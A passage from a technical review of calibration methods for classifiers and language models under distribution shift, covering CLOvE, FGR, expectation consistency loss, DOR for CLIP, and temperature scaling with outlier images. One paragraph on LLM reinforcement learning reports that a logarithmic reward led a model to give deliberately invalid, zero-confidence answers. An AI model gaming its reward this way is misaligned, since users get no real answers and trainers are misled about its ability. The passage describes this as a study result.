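
Real networks are not linear in their inputs and may use many spurious features. Data from four hospitals would provide enough domains for only one such feature. Wald and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as motivation for their method, not as a full justification.

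### Accuracy in new domains

Among networks trained on coloured digits, low average ECE across the training domains predicted high accuracy in a new domain, with a correlation of −0.92 between ECE and accuracy across 300 networks from three training methods. In the version of the task where digit shape predicts the label 75% of the time, the network with the best in-domain accuracy (85.4%) classified only 11.0% of test images correctly, almost exactly as expected of a classifier that relies on colour. Choosing a network with low ECE instead, and accepting in-domain accuracy below 75%, raised test accuracy to 65.0%.

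Wald and colleagues then used real data from WILDS. They fine-tuned the top layers of trained networks with CLOvE on held-out data from several domains. For comparison, they used isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve that maps a network's outputs to new probabilities. They fitted one version to the pooled data and another to minimise the error in the worst domain. The table gives accuracies for networks that were first trained in the ordinary way.

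| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Isotonic, pooled | Isotonic, worst domain | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue), unseen hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| FMoW (land use in satellite images), worst region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments), average over groups mentioned | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

The gains are large, although results from ordinary training on Camelyon17 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs (4.9 with CLOvE). Isotonic regression can raise the accuracy of a two-class classifier because it moves the point where the output crosses 50%.

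Some of CLOvE's advantage may come from the extra training, since the comparison does not include a network whose top layers were fine-tuned on the same held-out data with cross-entropy alone. Wald and colleagues also report accuracy but not calibration error in the new domains, so the experiments do not show how well calibrated a CLOvE network is in a new hospital.

Data from several domains can also help with calibration after training. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) argues that calibration transfers better when the calibration data overlap more with the unknown domain where the classifier will be used. It fits calibration models across several domains to increase this overlap.

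### Filtered images and projected gradients

A developer with labelled images from a single source cannot use CLOvE. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* proposes FGR for this case. FGR assumes that shifts mostly change fine patterns in an image, such as noise and texture, and leave larger shapes intact.

In each epoch, FGR removes fine detail from a random 5% of the training images in the same way as JPEG compression. It splits each image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, rounds the strengths of these patterns and converts the result back into pixels. The filtered images keep their labels, which unrelated outliers do not have.

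Filtering also removes details that help with ordinary images, and strong filtering made networks underconfident in-domain. FGR therefore computes two gradients at each step. The main gradient, $g_{\text{main}}$, comes from the classification loss on filtered and unfiltered images. The calibration gradient, $g_{\text{cal}}$, comes from a smooth version of the ECE on unfiltered training images only. If their dot product is negative, following the main gradient would worsen in-domain calibration, so FGR removes the conflicting part:

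$$g = g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\|g_{\text{cal}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{cal}}$$

Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients of its main and calibration losses are $g_{\text{main}} = (2, 1)$ and $g_{\text{cal}} = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is −1, so FGR projects the main gradient to get $(1.5, 1.5)$, which is perpendicular to $g_{\text{cal}}$. A small enough step along this corrected gradient leaves the calibration loss almost unchanged. If the dot product is not negative, FGR uses the main gradient as it is. The projection requires no coefficient to balance the two losses.

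The guarantee covers a plain gradient step on the training images, but the optimisers in the experiments also used gradients from earlier steps. As with FALCON, calibration on the training images may not carry over to new ones.

FGR's main loss is dual focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that already improves calibration. The table therefore includes networks trained with dual focal loss alone. It gives the ECE on shifted test images, which for iWildCam are wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

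| Test images | Ordinary training | Ordinary, temperature scaling | Dual focal loss | FGR | FGR, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.122 | 0.062 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| iWildCam | 0.150 | 0.036 | 0.070 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| FMoW | 0.419 | 0.057 | 0.266 | 0.251 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.226 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

On Camelyon17, FGR lowered the ECE by 81% compared with ordinary training, but dual focal loss alone achieved almost all of this reduction. Filtering and projection helped more with the calibration error computed separately for each class, which fell from 0.100 with dual focal loss to 0.057 with FGR. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2%. On FMoW, temperature scaling had a far larger effect than FGR.

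The clearest gain in ECE is on the artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, but it may not be stable. In a separate test of batch sizes, FGR had an ECE of 0.122 on these images at the default size of 128. The projection did not always preserve in-domain calibration. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the in-domain ECE was 0.015 with dual focal loss and between 0.025 and 0.028 with FGR. Full training with FGR took 18.5% longer than with cross-entropy. FGR does not identify inputs from unknown classes, and it helped less when the shift was in visual style, such as from photographs to clip art.

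### Unlabelled inputs from the target

In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) use unlabelled inputs from the target domain during training. They assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not.

Covariate shift does not always harm calibration. Suppose that, among source inputs with 80% confidence, half are easy ones that the classifier gets right 90% of the time and half are hard ones that it gets right 70% of the time. Its average accuracy is then 80%, which matches its confidence. If only 20% of the target inputs at this confidence are easy, the accuracy falls to 74% and the classifier is overconfident. But if the target inputs are all of a new kind that it gets right 80% of the time, it stays calibrated, however much they differ from the source inputs. Dong and colleagues prove that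 a classifier calibrated on the source domain stays calibrated on the target domain exactly when, at every confidence level, the average true probability of being right is the same in both domains.

Their expectation consistency loss (ECL) penalises departures from this condition. Without target labels, it has to estimate the probability of being right. An additional output of the network, trained on labelled source data, gives an estimate $h(x)$ for each input. In its simplest form, the loss groups inputs into confidence bins and compares the average estimates:

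$$L_{\text{ECL}} = \sum_{j} w_j \, \bigl| \bar{h}_{\text{source},\,j} - \bar{h}_{\text{target},\,j} \bigr|$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of target inputs in bin $j$. A bin with 30% of the target inputs and average estimates of 0.85 for the source and 0.60 for the target adds 0.075 to the loss. For training, Dong and colleagues replace the bins with smooth weights. They also keep running averages of the estimates across batches, because averages from one small batch would bias the gradient.

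The loss compares the two domains with each other, not confidence with accuracy. It is zero if the network is equally overconfident in both, so the method also needs a network that is well calibrated on the source. The estimate $h(x)$ can fail too, because it comes from source data and may be wrong on the target inputs that differ most from it.

Dong and colleagues tested ECL on digits, on pictures in different styles and on sketches of ImageNet classes. The table gives the ECE on the target domain. PseudoCal, a competing method, calibrates on synthetic target data made with Mixup. The last column gives the results for networks trained with a calibration loss on labelled target data.

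| Target (network) | Ordinary training | Temperature scaling | PseudoCal | ECL | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, MNIST (LeNet-5) | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| House numbers (LeNet-5) | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.524 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
| Art paintings (ResNet-50) | 0.331 | 0.319 | 0.079 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet sketches (ViT-L) | 0.558 | 0.537 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.015 |

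ECL lowered the ECE by 65% to 78% in these four cases, and accuracy changed by at most about 2 points in any of the tests. ECL often beat PseudoCal by only a small margin, with house numbers the main exception. Even on house numbers, an ECE of 0.215 is too high for the model's confidence to be trusted, and labels from the target domain would reduce it much further.

Unlike a collection of unrelated photographs, target inputs contain information about which kinds of shifted image the network will receive and how often. Because this information is specific to one target, a new target requires new inputs and further training.

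ECL also cannot replace CLOvE when the relation between inputs and labels changes. In the coloured digits, a red 3 has a different probability of belonging to the first group in each domain, which violates the covariate shift assumption. An estimate $h(x)$ learned from the training domains would still rely on colour in the test domain, where colour usually predicts the wrong group.

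## Outliers in the fine-tuning of pretrained models

The networks in the previous sections are mostly poorly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs at first, and the added term has to correct this. A model pretrained on very large and varied data may instead start out well calibrated on many tasks and lose that calibration when fine-tuned for a single task. An outlier term can then preserve the pretrained model's behaviour on inputs outside the fine-tuning data instead of imposing uniform predictions.

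Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, use outliers this way for CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text. They divided the classes of 11 image datasets into two halves. Before fine-tuning, CLIP had an average ECE of 0.036 on the first half and 0.046 on the second. After fine-tuning on the first half with CoOp, a common method, the ECE was 0.031 on the first half but 0.146 on the second.

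### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which turn images and texts into vectors of the same length. To classify an image $x$, it puts each class name into a template, such as "a photo of a cat", and compares the image with each of the resulting texts $t_c$. The logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c = 100 \cos\bigl(\phi(x), \psi(t_c)\bigr).$$

Multiplying the cosines by 100 makes confidence very sensitive to small changes in the vectors. Cosines of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 give logits of 30, 28 and 25 and a confidence of 88%. If the two lower cosines each drop by 0.02, the confidence rises to 98%.

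CoOp, a form of prompt tuning, replaces the words of the template with 16 trainable vectors and adjusts them to lower the cross-entropy on 16 labelled images per class. Both encoders stay fixed. The classes used in training are called base classes, and the rest are called new classes. CLIP classifies images of new classes by placing their names after the same trained vectors. It can therefore be right about classes it never saw in fine-tuning, so uniform predictions would be the wrong goal for them.

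### Why prompt tuning upsets calibration

Cross-entropy lowers the cosine similarity between each training image's vector and the text vectors of the wrong classes. The image vectors cannot change, so training moves the text vectors of the base classes apart. Because all class names share the same trained vectors, the text vectors of the new classes spread out too. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on a dataset of human actions by measuring the average distance between each text vector and its nearest neighbours.

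A wider spread increases the gaps between logits, which raises confidence. Accuracy also rises on the base classes, from 69.5% to 83.0%, and calibration stays good. But it falls on the new classes, from 74.3% to 61.7%, which leaves the model overconfident on them.

Another method, KgCoOp, adds a term that keeps the text vectors of the base classes close to their original positions. Confidence therefore stays near its original level for all classes, and the ECE on new classes is only 0.045. Accuracy on the base classes still rises to 82.3%, so the model becomes underconfident on those classes, with an ECE of 0.058.

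### Dynamic Outlier Regularization

Dynamic Outlier Regularization (DOR), the method of Wang and colleagues, applies the restriction to other words instead of the base classes. It chooses and uses these words as follows:

1. Take the nouns in WordNet, an English lexical database of more than 150,000 words, and remove the names of the base classes.
2. For each noun, compute the average cosine similarity between its original text vector and those of the base classes.
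3. Keep the 5,000 nouns with the highest averages.
4. At each training step, draw a random batch of $B$ of these nouns and compute the added loss.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOR}} = 1 - \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \cos\bigl(\psi(t'_{o_b}), \psi(t_{o_b})\bigr),$$

where $t_{o_b}$ is noun $o_b$ in the original template and $t'_{o_b}$ is the same noun after the trained vectors. Two nouns with cosines of 0.95 and 0.85 give a loss of 0.10. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{DOR}}$, with $\lambda = 8$ for CoOp and 2 for other tuning methods.

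For a dataset of aircraft models, the selected nouns include "airliner" and "jetliner". For human actions, they include "weightlifting" but also "going", so the selection is only roughly related to the task.

The cosine in DOR compares two versions of the same text vector, whereas Mitros and Mac Namee's terms compare predictions for two different inputs. DOR uses no outlier images or predictions about outliers, so it provides no check on whether confidence is justified. It can only preserve CLIP's existing calibration, which may be poor. On microscope images of tissue, the original CLIP had an ECE of 0.153 on new classes. CoOp raised this to 0.613, and DOR brought it back to 0.150.

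In the experiments, the gradient of DOR's loss was nearly perpendicular to the cross-entropy gradient, with a cosine mostly between −0.1 and 0.1. For KgCoOp and two similar methods, the cosine was mostly negative, so their added terms interfered with learning the base classes.

### Calibration on base and new classes

Wang and colleagues added DOR to nine prompt-tuning methods. The table gives the average ECE over the 11 datasets for six of them.

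| Tuning method | Base classes | Base classes, with DOR | New classes | New classes, with DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.146 | 0.065 |
| CoCoOp | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| MaPLe | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| DEPT | 0.060 | 0.077 | 0.146 | 0.075 |
| KgCoOp | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| CoPrompt | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.047 |

The paper summarises the result for CoOp as an average reduction in ECE of 8.09%. This figure is in percentage points and covers only the new classes, where the ECE fell from 14.58% to 6.49%, a relative reduction of 55%. Averaged over base and new classes, the ECE fell by 4.24 points.

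DOR lowered the ECE on new classes for all nine methods. It also raised the ECE on base classes for eight of them, usually by very little, but by 1.6 points for DEPT. These results show that DOR greatly reduces the trade-off between base and new classes, but they don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that DOR breaks it.

Part of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. With DOR, CoOp's accuracy on new classes rose from 61.7% to 72.0%, close to the original CLIP's 74.3%. If the average confidence had not changed, this gain would have reduced overconfidence by 10 points, more than the drop in ECE.

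WordNet contains some of the new class names, which could give DOR an unfair advantage. Removing them raised CoOp's ECE on new classes only slightly, from 0.065 to 0.068.

A single temperature fitted on ImageNet lowered CoOp's ECE on new classes to 0.080 but raised it to 0.083 on base classes, which did not need lower confidence. Still, the temperature worked better than DOR on new classes for three of the five tuning methods compared. A user who knows which classes were in the fine-tuning data could apply the temperature only to the other classes.

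### Shifted images of known classes

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on all the ImageNet classes and tested it on four shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and especially difficult photographs. Every test image belonged to a class seen in training. DOR lowered CoOp's average ECE from 0.072 to 0.049, almost the same as the original CLIP's 0.048, and raised accuracy from 57.7% to 59.7%. For MaPLe, it lowered the ECE from 0.052 to 0.046.

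The improvement was uneven. CoOp's ECE fell from 0.153 to 0.111 on the difficult photographs, but rose from 0.008 to 0.016 on ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renditions, and from 0.011 to 0.016 on ordinary ImageNet images.

### The choice of words matters little

For image classifiers trained from scratch, the choice of outliers often determined whether the method worked. DOR is much less sensitive to this choice. The table compares several sets of outlier words for CoOp.

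| Words in the added loss | ECE, base classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.146 |
| Most similar to the base classes | 0.027 | 0.071 |
| Random | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Least similar to the base classes | 0.030 | 0.077 |
| The new class names themselves | 0.031 | 0.043 |

Results with similar and random words differ by less than the gap between two published results for the default method (0.065 and 0.071). This is probably because every word passes through the same 16 trained vectors, so restricting their effect on some words also restricts it on most others. Even ten outlier words considerably improved calibration on new classes.

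Contrary to this pattern, choosing the nouns by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity lowered the ECE on new classes to 0.047. Wang and colleagues called this surprising but kept cosine similarity because it is more common.

### Outlier images

Some tuning methods change CLIP's image vectors instead of its text vectors. For these, Wang and colleagues used outlier images from half of the ImageNet classes, chosen to differ as much as possible from the fine-tuning classes. They tested this with two such methods on four datasets. The outliers lowered the average ECE on new classes from 0.070 to 0.056 with visual prompt tuning, and from 0.067 to 0.051 with CLIP-Adapter, which adds a small trainable module. Calibration on the base classes hardly changed.

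About four fifths of the improvement for visual prompt tuning came from one texture dataset, where the ECE fell from 0.130 to 0.084. The evidence for outlier images is therefore weaker than the evidence for outlier words.

### Similar results without outliers

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, try to preserve CLIP's calibration using only the base classes. They add two terms to the cross-entropy. The first uses the margin $m_i$, the difference between the logit of the correct class and the highest logit among the others:

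$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha \, \text{mean}(m_1, \dots, m_B) + \beta \, \text{Var}(m_1, \dots, m_B)$$

This loss is lower when margins are larger on average and vary less. Margins of 2, 4 and 6 have the same mean as three margins of 4, but a variance of 2.67 instead of 0, so their loss is higher. The term is meant to prevent underconfidence on base classes without causing extreme confidence on a few images.

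The second term compares the text vectors of the base classes before and after tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{moment}} = \|\tilde{\mu} - \mu_0\|^2 + \|\tilde{\Sigma} - \Sigma_0\|_F^2$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the original vectors, and $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\Sigma}$ are those of the tuned ones. The last part adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices. Unlike KgCoOp, this term does not tie each class to its old position. Two classes could swap vectors without changing it, because the mean and covariance would stay the same.

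On the same 11 datasets, the two terms lowered CoOp's ECE from 0.064 to 0.029 on base classes and from 0.125 to 0.048 on new ones. For MaPLe, it fell from 0.032 to 0.028 on base classes and from 0.058 to 0.042 on new ones. The paper's final results on new classes are slightly better than DOR's for both tuning methods. This does not establish which approach is better, because the paper's main comparisons do not include DOR and its CoOp baseline differs from that of Wang and colleagues, partly because of different training settings.

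CoOp's accuracy on new classes rose only from 68.3% to 69.3%, so the drop in ECE must come mainly from lower confidence. DOR, by contrast, also recovered much of the lost accuracy.

An ablation on ten datasets helps separate the effects of the two terms. For MaPLe with the margin term alone, the reported average ECE on new classes is 0.051, but the ten individual values average 0.062, the same as for ordinary MaPLe on these datasets. Adding the second term lowered the average to 0.045. The improvement on new classes thus appears to come from keeping the text vectors near their original distribution, which is also how DOR works. Sharifdeen and colleagues achieve this without outliers, so outlier words are not the only way to preserve calibration.

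### An earlier method for BERT

Some older work starts from language models that have no calibrated classifier to preserve. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify text. On news articles in 15 categories, BERT was more accurate than a small network trained from scratch (87.4% against 83.9%), but its ECE was more than twice as high (0.095 against 0.040).

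One method for fine-tuning pretrained models adds two regularisation terms, each with a weight of 1. Both use training texts altered by changing the vectors that represent the words.

The first term concerns examples on the data manifold, the region where realistic inputs lie. It changes each entry of a text's vectors by at most 0.0001 to make BERT's internal features for that text more similar to those of another training text, and mixes 10% of the other text's label into the original label. The printed formula minimises the cosine between the two sets of features, which would make them less similar, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.

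The second term concerns examples off the manifold. It creates adversarial examples by moving the vectors by 0.001 per entry, then rewards high entropy:

$$R_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{x''} \Bigl[ \sum_k p_k(x'') \log p_k(x'') \Bigr]$$

This equals $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \mathcal{U})$ minus the constant $\log K$, so training again favours uniform predictions. When Kong and colleagues made the changes too small, the altered texts stayed close to the real data, and the model became underconfident.

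For detection, they replaced the AUROC with a score that depends on the confidence values themselves. They flagged every text below a confidence threshold as an outlier and computed the F1 score, which combines the share of outliers found with the share of flags that are correct. They then averaged the F1 score over thresholds up to 0.5. A high average requires low confidence on outliers. The table gives results for all 20 news categories, with sentences from film reviews as outliers.

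| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 0.116 | 21.7 |
| Ordinary, temperature scaling | 84.6% | 0.082 | 32.6 |
| Entropy reward on the original texts | 84.8% | 0.061 | 47.0 |
| Off-manifold term only | 83.9% | 0.080 | 55.4 |
| On-manifold term only, larger changes | 85.7% | 0.044 | 38.0 |
| Both terms | 84.5% | 0.044 | 63.9 |

The off-manifold term was important for the outliers, but the on-manifold term alone reached the best in-domain ECE once its changes were ten times larger. Across six classification tasks, the full method had the lowest ECE on five, with values from 0.030 to 0.044. Outliers from similar sources remained very difficult to detect. With 15 news categories for training and the other five as outliers, the detection score rose only from 2.7 to 9.7 out of 100.

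### Large language models

Few studies have added an outlier term to the training of a large language model (LLM) and measured calibration, although LLMs have a problem like CLIP's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions are much worse calibrated than the pretrained models they come from, and attributes this to the later training. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commercial models it tested were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

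Choosing the answers to unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data is the closest equivalent to choosing a target for outliers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) shows that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers it learned for unfamiliar training questions. A model trained to answer those questions with "I don't know" tends to reply the same way to other unfamiliar questions. The paper's goal is to reduce false statements, and a refusal provides no probability to compare with accuracy.

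In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions and measured its calibration. They varied the share of known questions, meaning those the model could already answer. The larger this share, the worse the calibration, both in-domain and on other datasets. When the model trained on known questions, its accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps while its confidence kept growing. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

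Their method, CogCalib, therefore does the reverse of an outlier term. It penalises high confidence, for example with label smoothing, only on examples whose cross-entropy is already low, and trains on the unfamiliar ones with cross-entropy alone. With label smoothing as the penalty, the ECE fell from 0.112 to 0.025 in-domain and from 0.234 to 0.148 on psychology questions outside the fine-tuning data. The unfamiliar questions had correct answers for the model to learn, so these results do not show what would happen with unanswerable ones.

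Ordinary fine-tuning for calibration also transfers only partly to new datasets. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), further training of a Llama 3.1 model on 3,000 questions from three datasets lowered the ECE from 0.195 to 0.024 in-domain, but only from 0.121 to 0.069 on a fourth dataset, where temperature scaling did about as well (0.068).

Recent methods often ask the model to state its confidence as a number and use reinforcement learning to reward both correct answers and good calibration. The choice of reward matters most on questions the model will probably get wrong. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right and states 40% confidence. If the reward is 1 point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the confidence, the expected reward is 0.16. With a logarithmic score in place of the squared error, it is −0.27. A deliberately wrong answer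 with almost zero confidence gets about 0 under either reward, so the logarithmic one favours answering such questions wrongly on purpose.

This happened in a small test in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). With the logarithmic score, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its ECE and accuracy were both 0. With the squared error, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid the problem in general and shows that it can also occur on practical datasets.

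Tan and colleagues come close to training on unanswerable questions with one of their datasets, in which each question has several source texts and they removed two at random. If a removed text was needed, the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. They reward the model by comparing its confidence with whether its answer was right, as FALCON does for distorted images, without assuming that every such question is unanswerable.

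*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on questions that lack necessary information, such as the definition of a variable. It trains the model to refuse and explain what is missing, so it mainly targets the quality of refusals rather than the accuracy of stated probabilities.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) shows how far calibration can generalise without outliers in training. The model states its confidence twice, once before any reasoning and once after the answer. It is trained to match the first number to the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question, and the second to whether its answer is correct. Training used only mathematics problems. The table gives the ECE of the second number for a 7-billion-parameter model.

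| Test questions | Accuracy with CALIBER | ECE, reward for correct answers only | ECE, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (in-domain) | 78.0% | 0.211 | 0.028 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.2% | 0.609 | 0.093 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63.0% | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.0% | 0.789 | 0.296 |

Much of the improvement carried over to other subjects, but the ECE was still high on SimpleQA, where almost every answer was wrong. A larger model with 30 billion parameters had an even higher ECE there, 0.399. Training with unfamiliar facts might help most on these questions, but Finlay and colleagues did not include any of them in the training data.

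## Comparisons with simpler calibration methods

CALIBER and CogCalib improve the calibration of language models without out-of-domain examples. Developers of image classifiers also have simpler options than adding an outlier term to the training loss. They can train the network normally and then use a few outliers to adjust its confidences, or they can regularise it using only in-domain images.

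### A separate temperature for each input

Temperature scaling uses one temperature for all inputs, so it cannot adjust unfamiliar inputs differently. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, leave the trained network unchanged and compute a temperature for each input from its energy, $F(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The energy can change even when the softmax probabilities do not. In their plots for DenseNet201, an image classifier, energy separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, and correct predictions from wrong ones, more clearly than confidence did.

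Kim and Kwon attribute this to cross-entropy training, which raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. This explanation is incomplete, because adding the same constant to every logit changes an input's energy but not the cross-entropy. A user therefore has to check the separation for each network.

The method needs labelled in-domain images held out from training and a set of unrelated images. It has four steps:

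1. Fit an ordinary temperature $T_0$ on the held-out in-domain images.
2. Compute the energy of every held-out image and every unrelated image.
3. Fit a Gaussian density $P_1$ to the energies of the correctly classified images, and another, $P_2$, to the energies of the misclassified and unrelated images together.
4. Choose two numbers, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, for the formula

$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(x)).$$

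The last step minimises the squared difference between the probabilities and the labels. An unrelated image has a label of zero for every class, so the squared difference is $\sum_k p_k^2$. Because the probabilities sum to one, this is smallest when they are all equal. Minimising it therefore pushes predictions on unrelated images towards uniform, as in Outlier Exposure.

Suppose that $T_0 = 1.5$, $\theta_1 = 2$ and $\theta_2 = 4$. The energies of correctly classified images have a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 3, and the other energies have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2. Before calibration, the network gives each of the three inputs in the table the same probabilities, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

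| Energy | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | Temperature | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.133 | 0.002 | 1.24 | 84% |
| −6 | 0.018 | 0.199 | 2.26 | 64% |
| −40 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.50 | 77% |

The input with an energy of −6 resembles the network's mistakes, so its confidence drops the most. An input with an energy of −40 is unlike anything in the calibration data, so both densities are practically zero and it gets the ordinary temperature. Because $T(x)$ has a fixed maximum, the method does not prevent ReLU networks from being extremely confident far from the data.

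Kim and Kwon report good calibration on in-domain, distorted and unrelated images. An earlier method fitted the calibrator on held-out images with added noise. According to Kim and Kwon, this improved calibration under distribution shift but worsened it in-domain.

### Outliers in ordinary temperature scaling

Kim and Kwon's method introduces unrelated images and per-input temperatures together, so an improvement could come from either. Roschewitz and colleagues separated the two by adding the same unrelated images to ordinary temperature scaling. They gave each of these images a label of $1/K$ for every class, mixed them with the held-out in-domain images, and chose the one temperature that minimised the cross-entropy on the mixture. This is the same loss as in Outlier Exposure, but they used it to fit a single temperature instead of millions of weights.

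Suppose a ten-class network's top logit exceeds the other nine, which are equal, by 6 on in-domain images and by 4.5 on out-of-domain images. The out-of-domain set is a tenth the size of the in-domain set. The table compares the two fitted temperatures.

| Test images | Accuracy | Confidence, in-domain images only ($T = 1.37$) | Confidence, with unrelated images ($T = 1.51$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 90% | 90% | 86% |
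| Shifted | 65% | 75% | 69% |
| Unrelated | 0% | 75% | 69% |

The unrelated images raise the temperature, which lowers every confidence. Overconfidence on the shifted images falls from 10 percentage points to 4, but the network becomes underconfident by 4 points on in-domain images. If we weight each row's gap by how common those images are in use, and no unrelated images appear, the higher temperature reduces the average gap only when more than about 40% of the inputs have shifted.

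A single temperature can do little to lower confidence on unrelated images without also lowering it on in-domain images. In this example, a temperature of 9.7 would reduce confidence on unrelated images to 15%, but it would also reduce in-domain confidence to 17%. A training term can change the logits of the two groups separately, so it still has an advantage when the goal is low confidence on unrelated inputs.

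### A comparison of 420 networks

Roschewitz and colleagues tested these methods on eight tasks with natural shifts instead of artificial distortions.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Change in the shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Photographs | 17 | Different subgroups of each class |
| Entity30 | Photographs | 30 | Different subgroups of each class |
| iWildCam | Wildlife photographs | 182 | New camera locations |
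| DomainNet | Photographs of objects | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings and drawings |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour tissue | 2 | New hospitals with different staining |
| Chest X-rays | Diseased or not | 2 | Another collection, with different scanners and patients |
| Retina | Severity of diabetic eye disease | 5 | Other countries and equipment |
| EMBED | Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Other scanners |

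For each task, they trained six architectures from random weights with five training losses, for a total of 240 networks. They fine-tuned another 180 from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. They then applied ten post-training methods, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Kim and Kwon's method, each with and without unrelated images. The unrelated images always came from Textures, a collection of photographs of surface patterns.

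Besides the ECE, the study uses the Brier score, the average over all inputs of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class of input $i$ and 0 for the others. For the cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the sum over the classes is 0.04 if the animal is a cat and 1.50 if it is a dog. The score needs no bins, but it depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it can improve without better calibration.

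Among networks trained from random weights, post-training methods with Textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both measures. Roschewitz and colleagues show the improvements in plots rather than as exact figures. In a statistical test across networks and tasks, methods with Textures differed significantly from those without, but not from one another. Temperature scaling with Textures was the most consistent across tasks and at least as good as Kim and Kwon's method. The unrelated images therefore seem to account for that method's advantage under natural shift, with the per-input temperatures adding little.

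A Textures set about 10% as large as the in-domain calibration set generally gave a good balance between in-domain and shifted calibration, although the ideal size varied by task. The outliers did not need to resemble the in-domain data, since Textures helped with mammograms and X-rays as well as with ordinary photographs, which are much more similar to the Textures images.

The choice of outliers often determines whether an outlier term in training works, but it matters less when outliers are added to the calibration set for temperature scaling. With a training term, the network has to learn from the outliers which inputs are unfamiliar. Outliers in the calibration set only affect how far the temperature rises, and any images that receive too much confidence can raise it.

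Density-aware calibration, another remedy for shift, sets the temperature according to how far an input's internal features lie from those of known examples. Roschewitz and colleagues combined it with several of the other methods. Adding it improved calibration substantially on mammograms, worsened calibration for some combinations on tumour tissue, and had little effect on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays.

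### The cost in-domain

Methods with Textures sometimes had a much higher in-domain ECE than methods without it. This trade-off appeared on five of the eight tasks: Living17, Entity30, tumour tissue, chest X-rays and retina images. It is expected for temperature scaling because, as in the worked example, a temperature high enough for shifted images is too high for familiar ones. Textures would probably also harm calibration under shift if the network were already underconfident on shifted images.

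For networks fine-tuned from foundation models, temperature scaling with Textures had the best average of in-domain and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks. These networks were also better calibrated under shift than networks trained from random weights, whichever post-training method they used. The likely reason is pretraining rather than size, since in a separate comparison larger networks trained from random weights tended to be worse calibrated.

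### Opposite advice for ensembles

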